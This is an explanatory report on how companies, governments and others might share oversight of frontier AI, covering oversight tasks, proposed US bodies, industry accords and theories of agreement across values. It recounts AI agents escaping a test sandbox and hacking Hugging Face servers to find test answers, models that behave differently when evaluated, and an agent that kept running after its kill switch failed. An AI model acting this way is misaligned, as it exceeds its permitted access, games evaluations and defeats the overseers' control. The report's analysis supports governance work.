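# Sharing Oversight of Frontier AI Among Stakeholders Who Disagree on Values

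## What is a multi-stakeholder oversight body for frontier AI?

A multi-stakeholder oversight body for frontier AI is an organization in which at least two kinds of party, such as companies, governments, civil society groups and independent experts, share decisions about the safety of the most capable AI systems. It might write rules for those systems, test them, check the companies that build them, or do all three.

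Frontier AI here means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. Many of those systems are agents, which are programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement. A developer is a company that trains frontier models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from a committee convened by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no threshold for model size or computing power, on the grounds that the boundary moves with the technology. The Australian government, which announced a plan for frontier AI rules in November 2026, describes frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". According to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government has yet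 to say which companies or models that covers. Someone has to set the boundary, and that choice determines which companies face oversight.

Who should oversee frontier AI became a pressing question in July 2026. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from trying. The agents had to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only path to the open internet was through one internal service. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts that they found an unknown flaw in that service, got out, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible; OpenAI named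 its own models five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's later technical report, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes, said the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers. It also disclosed that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff had looked into it and let the evaluation continue. So OpenAI was warned in time, and its own employees judged the warning. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

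### Five tasks

"Oversight" is a loose word for at least five different jobs, and nothing requires one organization to do them all:

- Setting standards: writing down what a developer must do, or what a model must not be able to do, before the developer trains, tests or releases it.
- Testing models: measuring what a model can do and how it behaves, for example whether it can break into a computer network unaided.
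- Auditing developers: checking whether a company does what the standards, or its own promises, require.
- Collecting incident reports: receiving accounts of failures and near misses, and passing the lessons on to others who could suffer the same failure.
- Imposing consequences: fining a developer, delaying a release, withdrawing a certificate, or ordering a system shut down.

The July incident shows why testing should be distinguished from auditing. As a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's evaluation gave a very clear result, but the company failed in its containment, its monitoring and its decision of 27 June. A tester looks at the model, while an auditor would have asked who receives such an alert, who may stop a run, and what happened the last time somebody raised a concern.

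The most visible gap was in incident reporting. California's frontier AI law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to notify a state office of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. KQED found that the law did not oblige OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion, because it covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it exempts the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. By contrast, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the intrusion was reportable under the EU's AI Act, but that future incidents may not be. The World Internet Conference committee examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

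The last two tasks also conflict. Timothy Laseter, a professor of practice at the University of Virginia's business school, warns that companies may hide failures if a report automatically brings punishment or a shutdown. Buie-Moltz (2026), in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, quotes him as wanting policy to maximize rapid disclosure above all. This is a reason to separate the two tasks, or at least to limit what the punishing body may do with a voluntary report, but it is not a reason to give up punishment. American aviation works roughly this way, with one agency investigating crashes and another regulating airlines.

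An oversight body needs to do more than gather information. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) borrows an account of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens that has three conditions: others can observe what the overseen party does, a competent body can make it justify its conduct, and that body can impose consequences when the justification is poor. Testing, auditing and incident reports serve the first condition. Standards serve the second by providing criteria against which conduct can be justified. Without the fifth task, the body cannot meet the third condition, however well informed it is.

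### What makes a body multi-stakeholder

A body meets the definition's requirement to "share decisions" only if members from more than one group can change the outcome. Many organizations include people from different groups, but that alone doesn't meet the requirement.

An industry club is not a multi-stakeholder body, because all its members are companies. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, mentions one example, the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded to work on frontier safety. A government agency does not qualify either. Australia's plan would require developers to accept independent evaluation of their models, report incidents rapidly and publish their safety frameworks, and a new regulator would enforce these requirements through what the government calls significant penalties.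 The plan touches all five tasks, and the regulator may well consult companies and campaigners, but officials would make the decisions.

Advisory panels are easy to mistake for oversight bodies because their membership can look right. The World Internet Conference report had contributors from Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, the British Standards Institution, the University of Cambridge and a UNESCO regional office. But it is a reference document that nobody has to act on, and it carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent the position of any institution or country. By contrast, a company's own board committee may have the power to overrule the chief executive, but its members are directors of the company it oversees and owe their duties to that company.

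The long-standing International Labour Organization does pass the test, because delegates of workers and employers vote there alongside governments. Its stakeholder categories are unusually clear. Most fields have no agreed rule for who counts as a stakeholder, and founders often pick individuals first and work out afterwards which group each represents.

### Delegation and its two sources

A body that does this kind of oversight usually has delegated authority, which can come from a government or from the companies it oversees.

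A government delegates oversight by law. The FRONTIER Act, a bill Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require independent audits of advanced AI developers. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) reports that OpenAI has backed the bill's provision for mandatory independent verification. Under such a law, an auditor's access does not depend on whether the developer likes the auditor.

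A company that voluntarily shares oversight can hand over authority only over itself, and it can usually take that authority back. Singh notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access comparable to what their employees have, which is much more than outsiders had before. But outsiders still depend on the company's consent. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI said that, as far as they knew, everyone who examined the July incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". In their view, no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate, Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development near certain danger points.

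An oversight body can draw on both industry and government. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, is funded by the brokers and answers to a federal regulator. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies have modeled their planned authority on FINRA. However, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they are going ahead without government oversight, in which case the authority would not answer to a regulator as FINRA does.

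### Three kinds of disagreement

Members of a shared body can disagree about facts, interests or values. More research helps with disagreements about facts but much less with the other two, so it is worth working out which kind they have.

Stakeholders may disagree about facts, such as how dangerous a given model is. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) reports that before July, companies argued that existing evaluation and containment methods would be good enough, and policymakers often treated autonomous hacking as a problem for later. Then a model escaped and hacked a company. Some questions about containment remain, but nobody can now reasonably hold that escape is only hypothetical. Other factual disputes are still wide open. The World Internet Conference committee considers the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe "insufficiently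 understood". Evidence also helps only if overseers can obtain it. Rost points to recent models that detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, a problem that remains even with full access to a model's internals and training records.

Disagreements about interests concern who pays and who gains. Some people in the industry worry that the planned standards authority will become a barrier to entry, above all for developers of open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Suppose a careful study showed exactly what compliance would cost each developer. The large companies and the small ones could both accept every figure and still want a different rule, and the small ones might object more loudly once they had seen the bill. What resolves this sort of dispute, when anything does, is a bargain: lower fees, an exemption, a longer deadline. (A member may also try to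 enjoy the safety that others pay for, which is free-riding.)

People who disagree about values disagree about which harms count, how much risk is acceptable and how to weigh benefits against it. The World Internet Conference committee ranks crime, false information and failures of critical systems as its top present concerns because they already hurt people, and assigns catastrophic risks to "forward-looking assessment". Someone who cares most about avoiding even a small chance of an irreversible disaster could put catastrophic risks first based on the same evidence.

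An invented example makes it clearer why evidence runs out here. Two members accept a test result: releasing a certain model carries a probability *p* of 1 in 10,000 of causing a disastrous cyberattack. Let *B* be the benefit of release and *H* the harm of the attack, each as the member in question values it. If both members simply weigh expected harm against benefit, each favours release when *B* > *pH*, or in other words when *p* < *B*/*H*. The first thinks the attack would be 1,000 times as bad as the release is good. Her limit is 1 in 1,000, so she votes to release. The second puts the ratio at 100,000, which makes his limit 1 in 100,000, and he votes against. Neither has misread the test, and running it again with more precision will not move either vote. (A third member might reject the whole calculation, because the people at risk never agreed to bear it.)

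However, both would have voted no if the test had put *p* at 1 in 100, and yes if it had put *p* at 1 in 10 million. Evidence can make the difference between their values irrelevant to a decision, even though it can't reconcile those values. This makes possible what legal theorists call an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people settle on a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it.

### The case for sharing oversight, and the case against

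The most practical reason to share oversight is that no single party has all the relevant knowledge. In July, Hugging Face knew that somebody had attacked it, but OpenAI had the records that could show who, and the public did not have both pieces of information until five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Developers understand their systems best, governments have legal powers and intelligence about threats, and outside researchers can look for faults without a product to protect. In November 2026, six governments and ten AI companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, which holds that no state, company or international organization can manage AI's risks alone. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists the governments of the United States and China, Google, and Meta among those that did not sign.

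The second reason is legitimacy. Decisions about frontier AI affect people who had no say in them, and people accept a rule more easily if someone who shares their concerns helped write it. Rost rated six existing arrangements for overseeing AI on six criteria and found that legitimacy, meaning public reasons that the affected people could accept, was under strain more consistently than the ability to correct or stop a system. These are one analyst's ratings of six cases, so they only suggest where the weakness lies.

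A standing body could also, in principle, act faster than a legislature, amending its definition of a reportable incident in weeks. California's governor vetoed a first frontier AI bill and signed a softer one the following year, but the law did not cover the year's most prominent incident, which occurred within seven months of its taking effect. This example only partly supports a shared body, because the legislature softened the bill to overcome pushback from companies that would also have seats on that body.

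The opponents' first argument is also about speed. Models change while the members negotiate, and a shared body may be quicker than a legislature but still much slower than a single regulator, because each additional party brings objections to hear and may have the power to block decisions.

Shared decisions can also dilute responsibility. Singh complains that talk of agents "going rogue" already draws attention away from OpenAI, which created the conditions for the breach. If an outside body had approved the test, OpenAI could also have pointed to the approval, and each member of that body could have pointed to the others. This worry seems serious, and it is a reason to keep the developer liable for what its models do, regardless of what the body has certified.

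The most serious objection is that private parties would hold power over public decisions. Branch argues that choices with large consequences for public safety and national security should be governed by legally enforceable standards, not left to the companies with the greatest commercial incentive to move quickly. Giving those companies a vote alongside others does not fully answer him, because nobody elected the others either. The companies also bring most of the money and expertise, so they may come to steer the body, a problem known as capture.

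The strength of the objection depends on the task. The public seems to lose little when company engineers help design a test or circulate a warning about a new kind of failure, but it loses a great deal if they can veto a penalty. Australia's plan separates these roles, with its AI Safety Institute supplying technical knowledge and the new regulator imposing penalties, but both are public bodies.

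## Which bodies are being built, and who controls them?

In July 2026 the head of Google's main AI laboratory proposed that the United States create a federally supervised body, with independent experts on its board, to test frontier models before release. By early December nobody had created it. The country instead had two voluntary arrangements: a government review with secret rules, and an accord under which each company hires its own auditor. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing a standards authority that would not answer to any government.

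### The Hassabis proposal

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his plan on 14 July. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, he had spent months briefing the Trump administration, rival developers and European officials, and wanted the body running before the end of the year. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within a day.

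In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a two-stage review. The Standards Body would choose benchmarks, and models that scored above certain thresholds on them would count as frontier-class. In the first stage, developers would voluntarily submit these models for testing up to 30 days before release. Testers would measure each model's abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and look for signs that it deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. In the second stage, which would begin once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier-class model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. This would apply to open and closed models from any country. Models below the thresholds would be exempt.

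Developers would help write the first tests, so they could train their models on the answers. Hassabis expects the body to eventually hire enough experts to write tests that developers never see. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers "if deemed necessary". Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) put that power in its opening sentence, but the essay gives it half a sentence and does not say who would decide that a slowdown is necessary.

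The essay also gives little detail about the board, which would hold control. Hassabis wants it to include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, but he doesn't specify the number of seats, who would fill them or how the board would vote. TechCentral describes the board as "majority-independent", but the essay contains no such promise, and Fortune (2026) presumes that the AI companies would also have representatives. By comparison, FINRA, the brokerage regulator he uses as his model, must have more public governors than industry ones, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out.

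Most of the money would come from industry, because the body would need scarce technical staff and a lot of computing power. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy see a parallel with the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The three would let companies pay for shared testing equipment but keep company money from the people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean.

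Even with cleaner funding, the pass mark would be a problem. Hassabis ends his essay with some large questions about values and the future economy, which he writes "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone". But the pass mark is also partly a question of values. A board of technical experts might estimate the probability of disaster, *p*, better than anyone, but it would have no special claim to choose the ratio of benefit to harm, *B*/*H*, for everyone else. The plan gives no seat to consumers, workers or anyone else who would bear the risk.

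Other developers agreed that Washington should have a role but disagreed about who should make the final decision. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants a federal agency like the one that regulates American aviation, with the power to block model releases from the day it opens, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Hassabis prefers a slower start, and there is a decent argument for it. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note that models reach the top scores on benchmarks, that published results often omit their uncertainty, and that a certificate is weak evidence about a system that changes after the test. An agency that relied on such tests would sometimes block the wrong releases. But somebody has to declare the tests good enough and end the voluntary stage, and Hassabis doesn't assign that job to anyone. If the companies on the board had to agree, they could delay the decision for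 years.

### The Treasury plan, the secret framework and the stalled order

Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was already reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The story, reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), describes an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA.

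Developers had their own reasons to want such a body. In June, US export controls had led Anthropic to temporarily switch off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI had made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted, and they could expect more predictable treatment from a regulator with settled rules. Wall Street firms wanted to reduce the risk of AI-assisted hacking. The plan would have let both industries help set the standards.

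The Bloomberg reporters could not establish what tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it, or how the SEC would supervise AI companies. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet sold shares to the public, but the choice of the SEC has a basis in law. Fortune notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations.

Meanwhile the administration built its own review, a voluntary framework that it presented on 4 August to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a developer may give the government a model for up to 30 days before release, and that officials from several agencies will examine it. During that time even the developer's employees would have limited access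 to the model. A June order from President Trump has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models qualify, and lets the government classify the benchmarks behind the decision. The administration doesn't plan to publish the framework. People familiar with it told Nolan that it appears to leave out open-weight models, and so would miss the Chinese models that worry Washington most.

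The first stage of the Hassabis plan arrived within three weeks, but without the Standards Body. The government has the voluntary 30-day review, while the independent experts and open-source representatives have no seats. Classifying test results is defensible, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks would help attackers. That risk is a much weaker reason to hide which models the framework covers or which "trusted partners" get early access to them. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that a rulebook known only to tech companies "doesn't work".

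The plan for a regulator got as far as a draft executive order before stalling. In late August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* described the draft as a call for a self-regulatory organization for companies that produce state-of-the-art models. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) describes a public-private organization that would supervise releases. Stan attributes the delay to a lack of support inside the administration, while 李 attributes it to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both explanations could easily be true. Zuckerberg also phoned Trump with his concerns in the week of 17 August, according to a Politico report cited in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026). By early September the White House was choosing between a FINRA-style body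 and a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's.

Constantin sees a pattern in which binding reviews become voluntary after companies speak to the White House. The first case doesn't quite fit. In May, Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier safety order after calls from Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. That order was already voluntary, and its draft expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. Sacks feared that a voluntary review would become mandatory in practice. The May draft allowed up to 90 days for the review, some companies wanted 14, and the August framework allows 30. Industry lobbying clearly had an effect, but in this case it delayed a voluntary scheme and shortened its review period.

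李 reports that after the draft order stalled, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of the Hassabis proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. As of early December, there was no reliable report of a launch, a leader or a list of members.

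李, relaying The Information's reporting, gives the fullest account of the authority's planned work. The authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify auditors. It would also specify what developers must do to honour their existing safety promises, and set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation and therefore which companies its rules cover.

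The incident rules may be the hardest to write. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents went beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. Nobody could read all the reports if developers had to file one for every such incident, but a rule covering only incidents that injured someone would miss the Hugging Face intrusion, as California's did.

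The working group has not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some of this testing. Some members of the group doubt that CAISI has the resources to test increasingly complex models and want to add further tests, but they have not agreed on how to divide the work. If the authority ran its own tests, it would control the resulting evidence and could use it to contradict a developer's account of a model. Otherwise, it would depend on what CAISI, hired testers and the developers chose to share.

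The candidates under discussion for the top posts come from both American parties. They include Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under President Biden; Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump on AI; and the investor David Friedberg. For scientific adviser, the group has considered Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and Paul Christiano. The companies had not formally approached everyone on the list, and some may already have dropped out. Christiano advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so he has ties to both the government's tester and one of the companies being tested. This overlap may be due more to the field than to him, because few people can do this work and most of them work for companies.

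A respected chief executive would help the authority's reputation, but whoever can appoint and dismiss that person controls the authority. For now that appears to be the three founders, who have not settled how other companies would join. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models are unlikely to be evaluated in the first round, but that the standards could apply to them later if their models reach the thresholds. They might then face rules they had no part in writing. The head of the Canadian developer Cohere has already called the big American developers a "cartel".

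Stan reports that the founders have not set out any enforcement powers. A private body can usually expel a member or withdraw a certificate, but it cannot stop a non-member company from releasing a model, and it can hold its own members only as long as they want to stay.

The founders already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which has similar aims. In July xAI was the only major frontier developer outside it, according to TechCentral. The new authority is supposed to go further by taking part directly in testing and having some enforcement power. 李 reports that one person who has worked with the Forum doubts this will help much, because companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organization just to answer public worry. That seems a fair warning. The authority will differ in substance from the Forum if it can refuse to certify an auditor hired by one of its founders.

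Rivals who set rules together also risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers can coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency. Fladgate reports that he replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests. The government would not supervise the authority, but it could still limit what the authority's members agree on.

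### The White House accord

Zuckerberg opposed a new regulator but wrote an alternative. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that the idea came out of a conversation with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, Huang gathered support for it, and on 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though they attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord.

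The accord fits on one page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it. Each company promises to monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, and to make sure that they don't hack into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of independent directors receives reports from both and ensures that the problems they find are fixed.

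Those layers fit the July incident fairly well. A separate internal team might have asked why the alert of 27 June didn't stop the run, and an auditor might have asked the same question. Either could have taken the matter to the directors. But all of this happens inside the company or under contract to it, and none of the four layers obliges a developer to report an incident to the government, the public or a victim such as Hugging Face.

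Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the signatories have no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers this an advantage because companies can choose a specialist without waiting for officials to license one. But auditors who want their contracts renewed have a reason to be lenient. Certification by the planned Standards Authority might reduce this problem if it arrives in time.

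It probably won't arrive in time for the first round. The accord had no timetable when the companies signed it, but on 3 December the administration's AI task force met them and agreed on some dates, which Reuters lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for those controls, and "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

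The auditors start work a month before the minimum standards are due, and perhaps before the Standards Authority exists to certify anyone. In the first weeks they could describe what they find, but would have little to compare it with except the company's own rules.

The accord sets no penalties. The Cato Institute points out that the FTC might act against a company that broke a public promise, so a voluntary commitment could have some legal force, though how much is unclear. The signatories promise "robust" controls, but nobody is responsible for deciding what counts as robust or whether a clean audit would protect a company from legal action. The Cato Institute argues that this vagueness, which companies might welcome, also gives the executive branch wide latitude to punish a company with little justification, and cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a warning.

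The accord's signatories have also agreed to meet and set standards and best practices, which is the Standards Authority's purpose too. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic belong to both groups. Meta, Nvidia and xAI have joined only the accord, so each group could develop its own set of industry standards. Zuckerberg has called the accord "a start", and the signatories acknowledge in it that governments may later turn its steps into law.

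A third set of promises, the Dumfries House Principles, appeared in early December. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed the ten guidelines for responsible development. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit, drafted the text after a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland.

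### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Companies now give outsiders access under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. In September, Amodei proposed giving third-party evaluators permanent access to verify a developer's safety measures. Anthropic and OpenAI have both pledged employee-level access.

A permanent evaluator would be an improvement on one who visits before each release. Fladgate describes an incident on 20 September in which an automated kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. A visiting evaluator would hear about this only if the company mentioned it. A permanent one with an employee's access could find out the same day and ask to see the logs. The public would benefit only if the evaluator were free to tell someone outside the company.

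International Business Times UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) points out that the pledges leave the choice of evaluator unsettled. A developer that picks its own evaluator can pick a friendly one and end the arrangement when the findings become awkward. Musk has suggested instead that rival developers test one another's models before release. They have the skills, but they would also learn each other's secrets, and knowing that rivals would test its own model next could bias each developer's findings.

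### Who appoints, who pays and who votes

The table compares these arrangements as they stood in early December 2026.

| Body | Who appoints | Who pays | Who has a vote | Tasks | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's Standards Body (proposal) | Not specified | Mostly AI companies | A board that includes independent experts and open-source representatives, in unknown proportions | Standards, testing; later, consequences | Nothing at first; later, a pass before release in the US |
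| Treasury-backed regulator (stalled) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; AI and finance companies would help set standards, and the SEC would supervise | Standards, testing | Unclear |
| White House review framework (agreed in August) | The administration | Unclear | Government officials | Testing | Nothing; developers volunteer their models |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Apparently the three founders | Not announced; presumably the founders | Not announced | Standards, including rules for incident reports and the certification of auditors; testing undecided | Not announced; no legal power |
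| Frontier Model Forum (operating) | Member companies | Member companies | Member companies | Standards | Nothing |
| White House accord (signed; first deadline 31 December) | Each company, for its own team, auditor and committee | Each company | Each company over itself; the signatories together on best practices | Standards, auditing | Nothing; the FTC might act on broken promises |
| Embedded evaluators (pledged) | Not settled | Not settled | Nobody outside the company | Testing, auditing | Nothing |

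No existing arrangement is actually multi-stakeholder. Only companies vote in the Frontier Model Forum, and only officials decide in the August review. Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor and judges its own controls, although a president signed it and officials helped set its deadlines. The embedded evaluators would see a great deal but have no power to make decisions.

The Hassabis body would qualify if its independent experts could outvote or at least block the companies. The Treasury's regulator might have qualified too if the SEC had been able to overrule it. Whether the Standards Authority qualifies depends on whether its founders give votes to outside experts, governments or public-interest groups, a decision they have yet to announce. Hiring Rice or Prabhakar would not have the same effect, because a former official who works for the authority represents neither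 a government nor the public.

Civil society groups have no definite seat in any of the seven bodies. As the last column shows, no body in operation can make a developer do anything. Australia's planned regulator would have that power, and the government announced it on the same day as the findings of a review into an OpenAI agent's intrusion on a government health website, as Piper Alderman reports. In the United States, the strongest action against a frontier developer in this period was an export control that the government imposed alone, under existing powers, and that led Anthropic to disable two of its models in June.

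## How can people with different values agree on oversight?

Suppose one of these bodies did give a seat to a civil rights group. The group would sit beside a developer that wants to sell its models and an official who wants to keep dangerous ones away from terrorists, and years of meetings might not bring their values any closer. Scholars have offered at least four explanations of how such people can cooperate anyway. The explanations differ most on what happens when one side grows stronger or an unforeseen case comes up.

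### Four accounts of agreement

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) describes how people who disagree about fundamental principles still decide legal cases together. They agree on the result and on a fairly narrow reason for it, without offering a broader theory than the case needs. When they disagree about an abstraction, they look for agreement on something more specific. For example, three people can vote for the same law protecting endangered species when one believes that humans have duties to nature, another worries about ecosystems, and a third hopes that some obscure plant will yield a medicine.

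If one of the three gains power, the law is safe for as long as her own reason still supports it. New cases are harder. People who share no theory can reason by analogy from cases they have settled, but at some point their reasons lead to different conclusions. A species that is useful to neither ecosystems nor chemists would split this coalition, and its members might not have expected the split because they never had to compare their reasons.

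In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls describes a more stable kind of agreement, in which citizens of different religions and philosophies all accept the same basic principles of justice, each for moral reasons from within their own outlook. This "overlapping consensus" should survive a shift in power, because people who think a principle is right don't drop it when they become the majority. In a new case, they argue from the principles they share rather than from their private doctrines.

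But Rawls was writing about the constitution of a democracy and citizens who have lived under it. A company has no conscience of its own, and although its directors may sincerely hold moral views, its shareholders can replace them. An overlapping consensus among governments, developers and campaigners is therefore hard to achieve, at least when an oversight body is new.

Rawls contrasts this consensus with a modus vivendi, a truce that lasts only as long as the balance of power. He compares it to a treaty between two hostile states. Each state keeps to the treaty because breaking it would hurt its own interests, and would break it if conditions changed. He also points to Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both believed that a ruler should uphold the true faith, so toleration would have ended once either side no longer needed it. When a new case arises under a truce, the parties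 bargain again, and the stronger one gets better terms.

The Future of Life Institute found that four large developers have weakened or dropped their commitments to pause near certain danger points. This is what one would expect of a truce once keeping it becomes burdensome. But a truce can still be worth having. The political theorist John Gray argues that peaceful coexistence is a better aim than consensus for people whose values conflict, and Rawls himself thought that a truce could turn into principled agreement as people got used to living under it.

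In a 1989 article, the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer examined how contributors to Berkeley's Museum of Vertebrate Zoology worked together in its early decades despite wanting different things. The director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence for his theories about evolution and the environment. His patron, Annie Alexander, wanted to preserve a record of California's disappearing wildlife, and the trappers mostly wanted to be paid. Grinnell taught everyone the same methods for preserving an animal and recording on a form where and when they had caught it. Trappers could fill in the form and Grinnell could use it without either sharing the other's goals.

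Star and Griesemer call such things boundary objects. Each group can use one in its own way, but it stays stable enough for all of them to recognize. An AI incident report could be a boundary object. A company that has suffered an attack would use the report to fix a weakness, a regulator to look for a breach of the rules, and a researcher to count failures. Star and Griesemer say less about shifts in power, although whoever designs the report form decides what everybody else records. The groups can handle a new case without trouble if each can fit it into its own work, but not when they have to give one joint answer, such as whether a developer may release a model.

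### Sunstein's idea in AI policy

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applied Sunstein's account to a dispute among AI policy researchers. Some worried about present harms such as biased algorithms, others about the long-term dangers of far more capable systems. Stix and Maas feared that if the two camps kept competing for attention, policymakers would come to see them as interest groups rather than a community of experts.

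"Bridging the Gap: The Case for an 'Incompletely Theorized Agreement' on AI Policy" recommends that people support the same policy for different reasons when their disagreement is unlikely to end soon and they share an urgent practical problem. The paper identifies four promising areas for such agreements: the publication of research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and protection against systems that covertly steer people's choices. On publication, one camp may fear criminals who exploit vulnerable people and the other may fear the open development of very advanced systems, but both can support a norm that researchers think about misuse before they publish.

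Stix and Maas offer some historical evidence, though it is thin, that experts have more influence when they agree on concrete goals. A public feud among nanotechnologists in 2003 may have reduced that field's political influence. By contrast, the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 set common standards for research on recombinant DNA, and a group of scientists who opposed missile defences helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. We can't learn much from these cases about how people with opposed values come to agree on such goals, since the scientists in the two successes seem to have had a good deal in common already.

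An oversight body that includes companies is also a harder case than the one Stix and Maas consider, because they assume that both camps want responsible AI policy. A developer may want that too, but it has a product to sell, so its agreement with a regulator has to hold despite conflicting interests as well as conflicting values.

Stix and Maas warn that because the parties have never examined their disagreement, they don't know where their agreement ends, and it may suddenly break on some future question. A careless agreement can also shrink to a vague principle, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". Stix and Maas call this a worst-of-both-worlds scenario, because the parties stop debating their principles openly and get no policy in return. They recommend tying the agreement to something concrete, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

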